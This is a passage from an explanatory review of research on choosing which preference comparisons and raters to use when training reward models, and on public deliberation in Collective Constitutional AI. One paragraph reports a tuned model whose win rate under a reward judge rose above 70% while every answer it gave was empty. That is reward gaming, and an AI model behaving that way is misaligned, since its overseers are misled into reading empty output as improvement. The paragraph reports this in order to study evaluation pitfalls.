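Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The GPT-5 results are more consistent and suggest that the active rule made results somewhat worse. On general instructions, win rates with the three GPT-5 judges were 53 to 58% for random selection and 49 to 52% for the active rule (50% means no improvement). The gap was widest for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, at 85% for random selection and 66% for the active rule.

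Oh and colleagues think a modern model's fresh answers are already so informative that careful selection adds little. That could explain why selection ties with random choice, but not why it does worse. A more likely reason for the losses is that newer models judge answers better from the start. When a model correctly scores one answer far above the other, labelling that pair barely corrects the model, so the rule wastes labels by choosing such pairs.

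### When a higher win rate means a worse model

Win rates alone can be misleading. In one experiment with Gemma and the Beaver judge, answers initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the model's win rate under Beaver had risen above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models could still answer standard benchmark questions.

Oh and colleagues found that active selection did better in some settings. When they tuned Gemma for harmlessness with random selection, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point in both cases. They suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile models.

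The full results make that benefit less certain. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under the active rule. One of those three combined DeBERTa with Llama tuned on general instructions, where random selection caused no drop. Each average covers three runs, and one collapsed run is enough to cause a drop this large, so the difference between six and three could easily be chance.

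### What the extra computing costs

The active rule also increased the time for each round of generating, selecting and training from 9 seconds to 181 on one graphics processor. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. If a human comparison costs $5, as in the earlier budget example, the rule would cover this cost by saving one comparison every 35 rounds. The extra time matters more when an AI judge supplies labels for a fraction of a cent, because computing time is then a much larger share of the total cost.

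For a developer who pays human raters, the strongest objection to this rule is that it didn't save labels. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so other rules might do better. They also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Studies that found a benefit

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, designed a rule for finding out which of two answers raters prefer, rather than the exact size of the score gap. For each query, their method estimates the gap and a margin of error around it. It then picks the query with the largest value of

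margin of error − |estimated gap|.

Suppose one query has an estimated gap of 2.0 with a margin of error of 1.5. The true gap probably lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the preferred answer is already clear, and the query scores 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. Another query has an estimated gap of 0.1 with a margin of 0.3, so either answer could be ahead, and it scores 0.2. The method picks the second query, whereas *G-optimal design* would pick the first because its margin of error is wider.

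Zhao and Jun prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed in an idealised case. If there are d unrelated preferences to learn, all easy except one with a small gap ε, a G-optimal method needs about d/ε² labels, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 preferences and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The analysis assumes that no gap is exactly zero. If a query splits the public almost evenly, the method could use a large share of its labels to determine which side has the slight majority.

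They also tested the rule on the human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They kept a small Gemma model fixed as a source of features and trained only the final scoring layer, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, scoring layers trained on comparisons selected by the rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons selected at random or by four active methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and later caught up.

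In another test, each trained reward model picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher average ratings to the picks of the model trained with the new rule than to those of the models trained with the five alternatives, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

Uncertainty sampling can also do worse than random selection. In an artificial example by Zhao and Jun, 40 of 100 queries had small gaps, and those 40 all tested nearly the same difference. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on them and learned so little about the other differences that it performed worst of the methods compared.

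Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, address this kind of repetition with a rule that favors both model uncertainty and prompts that differ from those already chosen. They report that it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. They also say that earlier attempts to apply this family of methods to preferences fell short of expectations.

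### Gains from selection mixed with extra labels

Two other studies from 2026 report gains from methods that combine selection with machine-made labels. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) generate 20 answers to each prompt and have each member of an ensemble vote for the best one. When the votes are widely split, the query goes to an oracle, here a reward model standing in for human raters. When the votes mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself.

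AERO also discards pairs as inherently ambiguous if their predicted preference is roughly between 29% and 71%. An ensemble that had learned the 62% rate for the presenter's two replies would therefore never send that pair to a rater.

In tests on small Llama and Qwen models with up to about 30,000 labels from an oracle reward model, AERO had a higher win rate than ordinary online DPO and two other active methods given the same number of labels. Its lead over SEA, the next-best method, was smaller on Llama than on Qwen. The same reward model also judged the win rates, so they measure performance only by that model's scores.

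AERO also differs from online DPO in more than how it chooses queries. Its language model learns from the ensemble's labels in addition to the oracle's. One answer in each oracle pair is also the highest-scoring of 20 answers according to some member of the ensemble, so the model may be learning from better answers. To isolate the effect of selection, Singhal and colleagues would need a version of AERO that sends prompts to the oracle at random and keeps everything else the same.

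*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematics and science problems. A language model solves each problem several times, and the method treats the most frequent final answer as the better one. An oracle checks the problems where the answers vary most, along with some consistent answers to unusual problems. The method also writes new practice problems, so its lead over random selection doesn't show the effect of selection alone.

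The baselines for CoAct provide a cleaner test because they include both random selection and Muldrew and colleagues' three rules. On school mathematics, one base model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 34.6% after four rounds with random selection, 37.3% with preference certainty and 39.4% with the combined rule. On harder competition problems, random selection scored 11.4% after the first round, slightly ahead of all three rules, while CoAct scored 8.5%.

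Xu and colleagues also prove that self-made labels can help even when some are wrong. If a developer adds 4,000 labels with a 20% error rate to 1,000 correct ones, their formula implies that the model trained on the correct labels alone would fall short of the best possible by at least

√(1 + 4,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)² / 1,000) ≈ 1.56

times as much. This assumes that the errors are random. A model that repeatedly makes the same mistake doesn't satisfy that condition, which is why CoAct has the oracle check some consistent answers too.

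### Why the results conflict

Researchers have reported gains from choosing near ties (Zhao and Jun), from discarding them (AERO) and from choosing the most lopsided predictions (Muldrew and colleagues). These findings can all be correct, because the experiments differ in where the answers and labels came from.

| Study | Candidate answers | Source of labels | Result compared with random selection |
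|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing dataset | People | No significant difference |
| Melo and colleagues | Existing datasets | People | Reports needing fewer labels |
| Zhao and Jun | Existing dataset | People | More accurate reward model |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Fresh | GPT-4 | Win rate usually higher, by up to 6 points |
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh | Reward models, GPT-5 family | No consistent gain, sometimes worse |
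| Singhal and colleagues | Fresh | Reward model | Higher win rate, with extra machine-made labels |
| Xu and colleagues (baselines only) | Fresh | Oracle | Higher on school maths, not at first on harder maths |

The three studies that used people's choices differ mainly in how they estimate uncertainty. Gleave and Irving retrained whole networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed, but this predicted error poorly. Zhao and Jun kept the features fixed, so they could calculate the margin of error from a formula. Most reward models' features change during training, so this result may not carry over to them. Melo and colleagues added variety among prompts, which still helps when the uncertainty estimates are poor.

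The number of labels matters too. With an existing dataset, any advantage must eventually disappear, because both methods end up using every comparison. Muldrew and colleagues' largest gain came at 256 labels, whereas Oh and colleagues trained on thousands of examples. But more labels don't always remove the advantage, since AERO stayed ahead with up to 30,000. Fresh answers can't fully explain the differences between studies either, because Muldrew and colleagues also generated new answers in each round.

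The starting model probably matters too. Muldrew and colleagues used small models from before 2024 that were often confidently wrong about what GPT-4 preferred. Xu and colleagues' base model got more than three quarters of the school mathematics problems wrong, so it also had many errors to correct. Oh and colleagues' models had already learned to imitate good answers on the same kinds of prompts. This difference would explain why much the same rule helped in the first two cases and not in the third, though no one has tested this explanation by varying only the starting model.

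A developer can find out which method works better for a particular project by having raters judge some queries chosen at random and others chosen by uncertainty, training a reward model on each set, and testing both models on a separate random sample of queries. If the test queries were instead chosen for being close to even, both models would look barely better than guessing.

### One judge in place of many people

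None of the experiments with fresh answers shows how selection works when a varied group of people supplies the labels. The preference experiments took their labels from one reward model or language model at a time, and the mathematics experiments used an oracle that can check which answer is right. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 50 pairs twice, it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, whereas InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

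When ratings come from a consistent judge, a prediction near 0.5 nearly always means that the reward model has more to learn, but human raters may be evenly split between the two answers, in which case more ratings would teach the model almost nothing. Experiments with a single judge therefore probably make uncertainty sampling look more useful than it would be with human raters.

The existing datasets contain real human choices, but usually only one per query. If a reward model gives one answer a 0.9 probability of being preferred and the rater picks the other, researchers can't tell from that choice whether the prediction was wrong or the rater was in the predicted 10% minority. Datasets with many raters per query, such as DICES and parts of Community Alignment, would let them check whether a selection rule picks queries that the model predicts poorly or queries on which people disagree.

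## Whose views does uncertainty-driven selection favour?

Uncertainty-driven selection changes which topics a reward model learns from, and some versions also change which people it learns from. Either change can alter whose preferences the scores reflect, even if the developer recruited a representative sample of raters.

### When contested topics take over

Suppose 10% of the queries in a pool are contested, meaning raters are split over them, but they make up half of the queries the software selects. If the reward model could learn each topic separately, this would do little harm, because the best-fitting gap for a query depends only on how raters judged that query. In practice, the model uses the same weights for all topics, so raters' choices on one topic affect the scores on others.

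The effect is easiest to see in a reward model with a single weight for warmth. Suppose raters pick the warmer reply 70% of the time on ordinary queries and 40% of the time on contested ones. Across the pool, where 10% of queries are contested, the rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, so the model scores a warm reply 0.71 higher than a cool one. In the selected set, where half the queries are contested, the rate is 0.55 and the gap shrinks to 0.20.

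The developer can correct this with the same kind of weights used for an unbalanced sample of raters. Contested comparisons get a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and ordinary ones get 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.7 = 0.67, the same as in the pool.

When raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, selecting prompts by topic also affects which raters are represented. Suppose group 1 writes 60% of the prompts and group 2 writes 40%, and that 5% of group 1's prompts and 17.5% of group 2's are contested, or 10% overall. If half of the selected prompts are contested, group 1's share of the selection falls to 47%, not far above the 43% at which the reward model in the two-group example switched to the brisk reply. The same weights of 0.2 and 1.8 bring group 1's share back to 60%.

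### What the correction costs

Real selection is messier, because the software picks queries one after another and each pick changes the chances of the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. If the pool contains N queries and the developer will label M of them, the weight of the query picked at step m is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1),

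where q is the probability with which the software picked that query at that step. With 10,000 queries, 1,000 labels and the selection above, the first pick gets a weight of 0.28 if it is contested and 1.72 if it is ordinary. These are closer to 1 than 0.2 and 1.8 because the developer will label a tenth of the pool. If the developer labelled all of it, every weight would be 1.

The correction works fully only if every unlabelled query has some chance of being picked. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring query doesn't meet this condition, and no weighting can make up for the queries it never picks. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time. If a tenth of picks are random, a query that the rule would otherwise ignore gets an early weight of about 9, so a few unusual labels can strongly influence a small dataset.

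Uneven weights can also reduce precision. By Kish's formula, 1,000 comparisons, half weighted 0.2 and half weighted 1.8, give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones. This rule of thumb assumes the weights are unrelated to the size of the model's errors. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted estimate can be more precise than the unweighted one if the software tends to pick the examples with the largest errors.

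A better estimate of the error doesn't always produce a better model. In their experiments, the weights improved linear regression, but neural networks that classified images did about the same or slightly worse. Their explanation is that overfitting makes a network's training error look too small, while selecting hard examples makes it look too large. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make the model worse.

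For reward models, this suggests that the weights help most when the developer trains only a final scoring layer, and less when training changes the whole network. Farquhar and colleagues tested neither case. They also measured only the networks' error and accuracy on test images, so the experiments don't show whether keeping each topic at its proper share is worth a small loss of accuracy. They do recommend the weights for testing a finished model, where overfitting no longer matters.

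### Choosing raters by reliability

Some methods select the rater as well as the query. They usually add one number to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(β_j · Δr),

where Δr is the score gap between A and B, and β_j is the reliability of rater j. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random. At a gap of 2, a rater with β = 1 picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 picks it 60% of the time. All raters share the same scores, so the model treats every difference between them as a difference in reliability.

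Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, built a decision problem, the Hidden Utility Bandit, around this formula. In their main example, a program that recommends conferences to a student must learn which kinds of paper the student finds relevant. At each step it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. The professors' reliabilities are 0, 0.01 and 50. A planning algorithm weighs the information an answer would provide against the value of recommending a conference immediately.

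In 20 simulated versions of this problem, the algorithm earned more over time than programs that asked questions on a fixed schedule. If it could choose when to ask questions but not whom to ask, it typically failed to find the best conference.

A less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask. One choice provides β² · p(1 − p) units of information about the score gap, where β is the rater's reliability and p is the probability that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer. A higher β also moves p towards 1, which shrinks p(1 − p) and can reduce the total.

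| Score gap | Information from a rater with β = 1 | Information from a rater with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0071 |

At a gap of 6, the reliable rater almost always picks the higher-scoring answer, which reveals little about whether the gap is 6 or 10. The less reliable rater's occasional mistakes are more informative. At a gap of 0, though, the reliable rater provides 25 times as much information. Uncertainty sampling selects queries with gaps near zero, so combining it with this formula assigns those queries to the raters estimated to be most reliable.

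### Choosing queries and raters together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the query and the rater in one step. They let β vary by topic, so the same person can be reliable on law and unreliable on music. The method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the reward model from the comparisons collected so far.
2. For every possible combination of query and rater, calculate how much the answer would add to the D-optimal measure of information, taking the rater's β on that topic into account.
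3. Put the best query to the best rater for it.
4. Add the answer to the data and start again.

In a simulation with 20 raters, 10,000 queries and a budget of 1,000 labels, the average error in the reward model's weights was 1.25 when the software chose both the queries and the raters. The error was 1.48 when it chose only the queries, 2.16 when it chose only the raters, and 3.30 when both were picked at random. The simulated raters all shared one reward, and the software knew how reliable each rater was.

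Liu and colleagues also tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with participants sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. They first estimated each group's reliability on each topic from preference data, which a developer starting from nothing would have to pay people to label. They then trained each reward model on 5,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of the two to four answers to each question. The table shows the average rating, out of 100, that participants had given the answers each model picked.

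| What the software chose | Labels added 50 at a time | Labels added 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and raters | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Queries only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both beat random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points, gains that are statistically significant but small. Choosing only the queries did worse than random selection. The ratings are averages over participants, so they don't show whether any group lost out. PRISM also has only one rater per conversation, so it doesn't record what a different group would have chosen for the same query.

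### How a dissenter comes to look unreliable

Freedman and colleagues also applied their method to a vaccine trial, in which the "raters" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test for COVID-19. The formula suits medical tests well because a patient either has the infection or doesn't, and a result that doesn't match the patient's status is wrong. The two groups who judge the presenter's replies have no shared correct answer of this kind.

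Suppose the shared reward model puts a gap of 2 between the answers in every query. One rater agrees with it on 88% of ordinary queries, like everyone else. On contested queries, which make up 40% of all queries, this rater has a settled preference for the other answer and agrees only 20% of the time. The rater's overall agreement rate is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.61, and the β that best fits it is log(0.61/0.39) / 2, or about 0.2. A careless rater who agrees 61% of the time on every kind of query would get the same β.

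Letting β vary by topic makes this worse. On contested topics alone, the best-fitting β for the dissenter is −0.69. If β can't be negative, it becomes 0 and the software stops querying this rater on the topics where they dissent. If β can be negative, the software may keep querying them, but it will count each of their votes for the brisk reply as evidence for the gentle one.

A whole group can almost disappear from the data in this way. Suppose all members of group 2 get a β of 0.2, and the software asks each rater in proportion to the information they provide on a close query. Group 2 makes up 40% of the raters but supplies only 2.6% of the comparisons. The pooled rate for the gentle reply rises from 0.62 to 0.88, and the gap rises from 0.49 to 2.01. Because β is also part of the training loss, each comparison from group 2 moves the scores only about a fifth as far as one from group 1 when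 the gap is close to zero. Whichever group dominates the early comparisons sets the shared reward, so with different early data group 1 could look unreliable instead.

Weighting could restore the 40%, but each comparison from group 2 would need a weight of about 15, and 1,000 comparisons would then provide only as much information as about 150 equally weighted ones. The developer would also have to remove β from the training loss.

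These results are derived from the formula, and the size of the effect among real raters is unknown. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased reliability estimates could lead a system to query some groups too rarely, and they suggest limits on how unevenly it may distribute queries. Their check of the estimates can't detect this problem because the simulated raters all share one set of preferences. Even with shared preferences, the typical error in the estimates was about 0.25 on a scale where the most reliable rater scores 1.

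### Telling dissent from noise

The simplest way to tell the careless rater from the dissenter is to ask the same question twice. At a gap of 2, the careless rater, with a β of about 0.2, would give the same answer both times in 52% of cases, and the dissenter would in 75%. Fifty repeated queries would usually be enough, as long as raters don't remember their first answers.

The pattern of disagreement also helps distinguish careless raters from dissenters. Careless raters depart from the majority on every topic, whereas dissenters do so on a few topics and in the same direction each time. A developer can fit two models to half of a rater's choices, one with a low β and the other with personal weights for features such as warmth, then test which better predicts the other half. If the model with personal weights does, the rater probably has a different preference.

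*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models built to predict individual raters do better for people whose opinions are common. The models did not do significantly better for raters who had supplied more labels. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that asking a dissenter more questions may not be enough to predict their views well.

All these tests need records that link each label to a rater. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing such records rather than only combined labels, so researchers can study where disagreement comes from.

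A developer who finds that raters genuinely disagree still has to choose between an average reward, separate rewards and a compromise. Liu, Shi and Sun leave this choice open in their 2026 survey. Rater reliability can't settle it, because a perfectly reliable rater may be on either side.

### Looking for the raters others miss

Software can also seek out unusual raters instead of avoiding them. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, first select a text and then choose one person to label it. They compared choosing that person at random with three rules:

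- **Rare labels** picks the rater who has most often given whichever label is rarest so far.
- **Unfamiliar text** picks the rater whose earlier texts were least like this one.
- **Unusual rater** picks the person whose past texts and labels least resemble those of the others available.

They tested the rules on existing human labels, including the DICES safety judgements of chatbot conversations. A small language model learned to predict the spread of labels for each conversation. The table shows its results when the software picked conversations at random, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is an F1 score out of 100. Mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and actual labels, where 0 is a perfect match.

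| How the software chose raters | Accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% of raters | Mismatch for the worst-predicted 10% | Mismatch with the overall spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7 | 0.453 | 0.100 |
| Rare labels | 15.5 | 0.450 | 0.101 |
| Unfamiliar text | 16.4 | 0.447 | 0.103 |
| Unusual rater | 16.9 | 0.370 | 0.142 |
| No selection (all labels used) | 12.3 | 0.479 | 0.105 |

The unusual-rater rule gave the closest predictions for the people whose views were predicted worst, but it fitted the overall spread of opinion less well. It was barely more accurate than choosing raters at random. Most of the improvement over using all the labels came from collecting one label at a time and stopping at the best point, which random choice also did. Random choice used 37% fewer labels than training on everything, while the unusual-rater rule used 30% fewer.

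Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On tweets labelled for moral content, the rare-labels rule raised accuracy for the worst-predicted raters from 37.7 to 42.3 when combined with uncertainty sampling of the texts. On hateful comments with very high disagreement, the same measure was zero under every method. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the approach needs a large and varied pool of raters for each text. DICES has an average of 73 labels per conversation, while the other two datasets have three or four per text.

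Seeking out minority views can also make them look more common than they are. Late in training on DICES, the amount of disagreement in the collected labels matched the true amount for 64% of conversations when the software chose raters at random, but for only 17% under the unusual-rater rule. In the presenter example, a rule that collected equal numbers of votes for both replies would turn both a 62/38 split and a 95/5 split into ties. Van der Meer and colleagues warn that such rules can be too sensitive to small minorities and to noise. A rater who clicks at random may look unusual, so a method that doesn't separate dissent from carelessness will select too many careless raters.

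### Asking the people whom AI predicts badly

A different way to find under-heard raters is to check whose choices an AI system gets wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a language model that guesses every person's choices from a short profile. The developer can replace only some of these guesses with the person's real answers. The value of replacing one is roughly proportional to

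s · w · (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

Here s is the expected squared error of the guess, w is a priority the developer can give to a chosen group, and U is 1 minus the average squared error over all of that person's labels. The setting ρ controls how much the method favours people with poor labels. At ρ = 1, an improvement counts equally whoever benefits. At ρ = −5, which the experiments used, the same improvement counts about four times as much for a person with U = 0.6 as for one with U = 0.9.

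Unlike the reliability formula, this rule compares the AI's guesses with each person's own preferences, so a consistent dissenter whom the AI misjudges should get more questions. In tests on four sets of invented people, Ding and colleagues replaced 20% of the guesses with correct labels, then tuned a small Qwen model on the result. A model tuned only on guesses predicted preferences less well than one tuned only on correct labels, and the mixed labels closed 75% to 86% of that gap on average. These tests used the setting that favoured both people the AI predicted badly and a priority group.

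The tuning experiments used synthetic preferences, so they don't show how well the method works for real minorities. Ding and colleagues also tried the selection step on answers to OpinionQA's survey questions, but did not tune a model on those answers.

The formula can still select people because their answers are noisy, rather than because the model has too little data from them. Even if the model correctly predicts the probability of each answer, its expected squared error is 0.25 for a person who chooses between two answers at random, compared with about 0.05 for someone who picks the same answer 95% of the time. The formula therefore sends more questions to the person answering at random, although their answers teach the model nothing.

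It can also overlook people whose preferences all language models predict badly. The developer doesn't know the true answers in advance, so the method estimates s by comparing the model's guesses with those of three other language models. Suppose all four models give an answer a 90% chance of being preferred by someone who would choose it 20% of the time. The estimated error is 0.09, while the true error is 0.65. If language models all predict a religious minority's preferences badly, for example, the method could underestimate the error for its members and give them few questions.

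### Trying it with live raters

All of these tests of rater selection used simulated answers or existing data. Live selection could produce different results, because raters who are repeatedly given contested questions may tire of them or leave, and raters recruited for an unusual opinion may start to exaggerate it.

A developer could test this by randomly dividing a representative sample of raters into three equal panels. In the first, software would choose raters by estimated reliability. In the second, it would look for unusual raters. In the third, every rater would get the same number of queries. The developer would train a reward model on each panel's choices, then ask a new representative sample to judge randomly chosen queries, some of them twice to check consistency. Comparing the three models' accuracy for people in the majority and for consistent dissenters would show which group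 each selection method favours.

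## What does public deliberation add to rating?

A rater picks one of the answers on the screen but cannot argue with someone who chose differently or propose a rule for future cases. In deliberative participation, members of the public propose, discuss or vote on principles for how an AI system should behave.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) contrast two schools of democratic theory. Social choice theory adds up the preferences people already have, as Bradley–Terry training does. Deliberative theory holds that people should weigh arguments together first, because they may change their minds. The researchers used Polis, an online tool meant to combine the two approaches, and they believe they produced the first language model tuned on principles gathered from the public.

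### From a thousand Americans to a constitution

Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and announced the results in October 2023 in *Collective Constitutional AI*. A web page invited people to help pick rules for a chatbot. Polis showed them short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and they voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". They could also add statements for others to vote on. The table shows which decisions the participants made and which were made for them.

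| Step | What the public did | What staff, software or a model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 US adults took part | Which public to ask, the traits to match, two screening questions |
| First statements | Nothing | 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution |
| Proposals and votes | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | The instructions, and a minimum of 30 votes before anyone could propose |
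| Moderation | Nothing | Which statements to remove or reword, leaving 275 |
| Selection | Votes determined the ranking | The ranking formula, the opinion groups, the cut-off |
| Rewriting | Nothing | How to merge statements and phrase them as instructions |
| Training | Nothing | The prompts, and a model's judgement of which answer fitted a principle |
| Evaluation | Nothing (paid raters compared the models) | Which tests to run |

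A survey company balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region, but the team couldn't match race with the company's tools. The screening questions probably mattered more. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues defend this by noting that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but having heard of a product is a much weaker test than reading news about it and discussing it. The team also screened people because pilots without screening produced a lot of spam.

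The staff's example statements also influenced the finished principles. At least four principles closely follow the examples, including those on torture and slavery, on threatening behaviour and on being as helpful as possible. Participants did vote for these statements, and might well have proposed something similar without the examples. Huang and colleagues think the examples are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first voters were especially likely to see them and 275 statements remained in the end.

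Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. They rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. The reasoning is sound, but staff still decided what the public could ask for.

### How the votes picked the principles

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*. Software first places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, then divides the map into clusters of people who voted alike. In this exercise it found two. A statement's score is the product of the agreement rates in all the groups:

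GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Suppose one group has 800 people and the other 200. Statement X has the support of 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one, while statement Y has 70% and 65%, respectively.

| Statement | Overall vote | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|
| X | (720 + 40) / 1,000 = 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Y | (560 + 130) / 1,000 = 69% | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 |

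X wins an ordinary vote, but Y wins on the product because both groups count equally whatever their size. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the exercise is still majority rule, which then governs users who disagree. The formula partly answers this objection, since even a group with 80% of the votes can't push X ahead of Y here.

Neither statement would have passed in the real exercise, where the cut-off was 0.723. A statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in each group, even if everyone in the other group agreed, or 85% in each if the two groups supported it equally.

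The protection covers only groups that the software finds. The published map shows groups of 708 and 386 people, which add up to 1,094, more than the stated 1,002 participants. If everyone in the smaller group agreed with a statement, it could pass with 196 members of the larger group against it, or 18% of the two groups combined. A religious minority of that size could not block a statement unless its members voted alike on enough other statements to form a cluster.

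A "Pass" vote also lowers a statement's score as much as a "Disagree" vote, so a statement with 80% agreement and 20% passes in both groups scores 0.64 and fails, although nobody disagreed with it. The cut-off is harder to reach with more groups. With five equally supportive groups, a statement would need 94% agreement in each to reach 0.723.

Each statement also received too few votes to sort borderline statements reliably. Spread evenly over 275 statements, 38,252 votes come to about 139 each, or roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. The standard error of a score near the cut-off is then about 0.05. The median statement scored 0.70, so a typical statement just below the cut-off had about a one in three chance of scoring above it.

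### What agreement reveals, and where it stops

An "Agree" vote shows whether people find something acceptable, which a comparison does not. A rule that protects the worst-off group can therefore use approval rates, as long as "Agree" means roughly the same to every group.

Approval votes also let a constitution leave a question open. Suppose participants vote on whether an assistant should prefer gentle replies to people like the panicking presenter, and the two groups approve at the same rates as they would pick the gentle reply, 90% and 20%. The rule scores 0.18 and is left out of the constitution. The opposite rule, with 10% and 80% approval, scores 0.08 and is also left out. A reward model trained on ratings would score one reply above the other, and which one would depend on group 1's share of the comparisons.

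But the assistant still has to reply to the presenter. Under the public constitution, it should give clear and concise answers and also promote good mental health, and these aims may favour different replies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. So on the questions that divide people most, an AI judge decides instead of the public, based on values from its own training.

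Participants mostly agreed with one another. The team measured polarisation as 1 minus the difference between the shares voting "Agree" and "Disagree", and the median was 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". That seems too hopeful when the statements include "The AI should be fair", since people on both sides of a dispute can agree with that.

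### How rewriting changed what people had approved

The team selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This kept the two constitutions comparable and made the training method more likely to work without modification. It also meant that the length of Anthropic's earlier constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

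Staff then merged similar statements, so participants never voted on some of the final wording. Even if 85% of people support each of two statements, as few as 70% may support both. Merging also stopped popular ideas from counting several times. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, while the public version combines repeated ideas. Huang and colleagues had good reason to merge statements, because some people had proposed ideas without seeing that others already had. But in the resulting constitution, a principle with 96% support has no more weight than one that barely passed.

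The last change alters the meaning. Constitutional AI needs instructions for choosing between answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone who wants a respectful assistant doesn't necessarily want the most respectful one. A blunt reply to the presenter could be respectful enough for nearly everybody and still lose every comparison on that principle.

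### Two models that differ only in their constitution

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds, the prompts and the human ratings of helpfulness. The public principles guided an AI judge on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, while ordinary raters still supplied the data on helpfulness.

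The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour rather than forbidding bad behaviour. The table gives the main test results.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
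| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores turn wins and losses into a rating. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the difference is small even if it is real. Its direction is also unclear, because the score is "harmfulness" in the results table but "harmlessness" in the text.

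The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a stereotype test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principles on accessibility. But the team trained only one model on each constitution, so a second pair trained with different random seeds would be needed to tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. When a user complained about someone with too many items in the quick checkout line, the public model recommended giving people the benefit of the doubt, while the other declined to judge. Both examples come from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how often ordinary users would notice any.

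On the survey questions in OpinionQA, the public model matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the model trained on Anthropic's principles. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which doesn't answer surveys as they would. A model can therefore follow the public's wishes about its behaviour more closely while reflecting their opinions less.

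None of these tests directly measured whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted more than a year after the exercise that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The prompts may not have tested some principles at all. Huang and colleagues used the same set of harmful prompts for both models and say that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. If few of those prompts involved disabled users, the accessibility principle would rarely have affected training.

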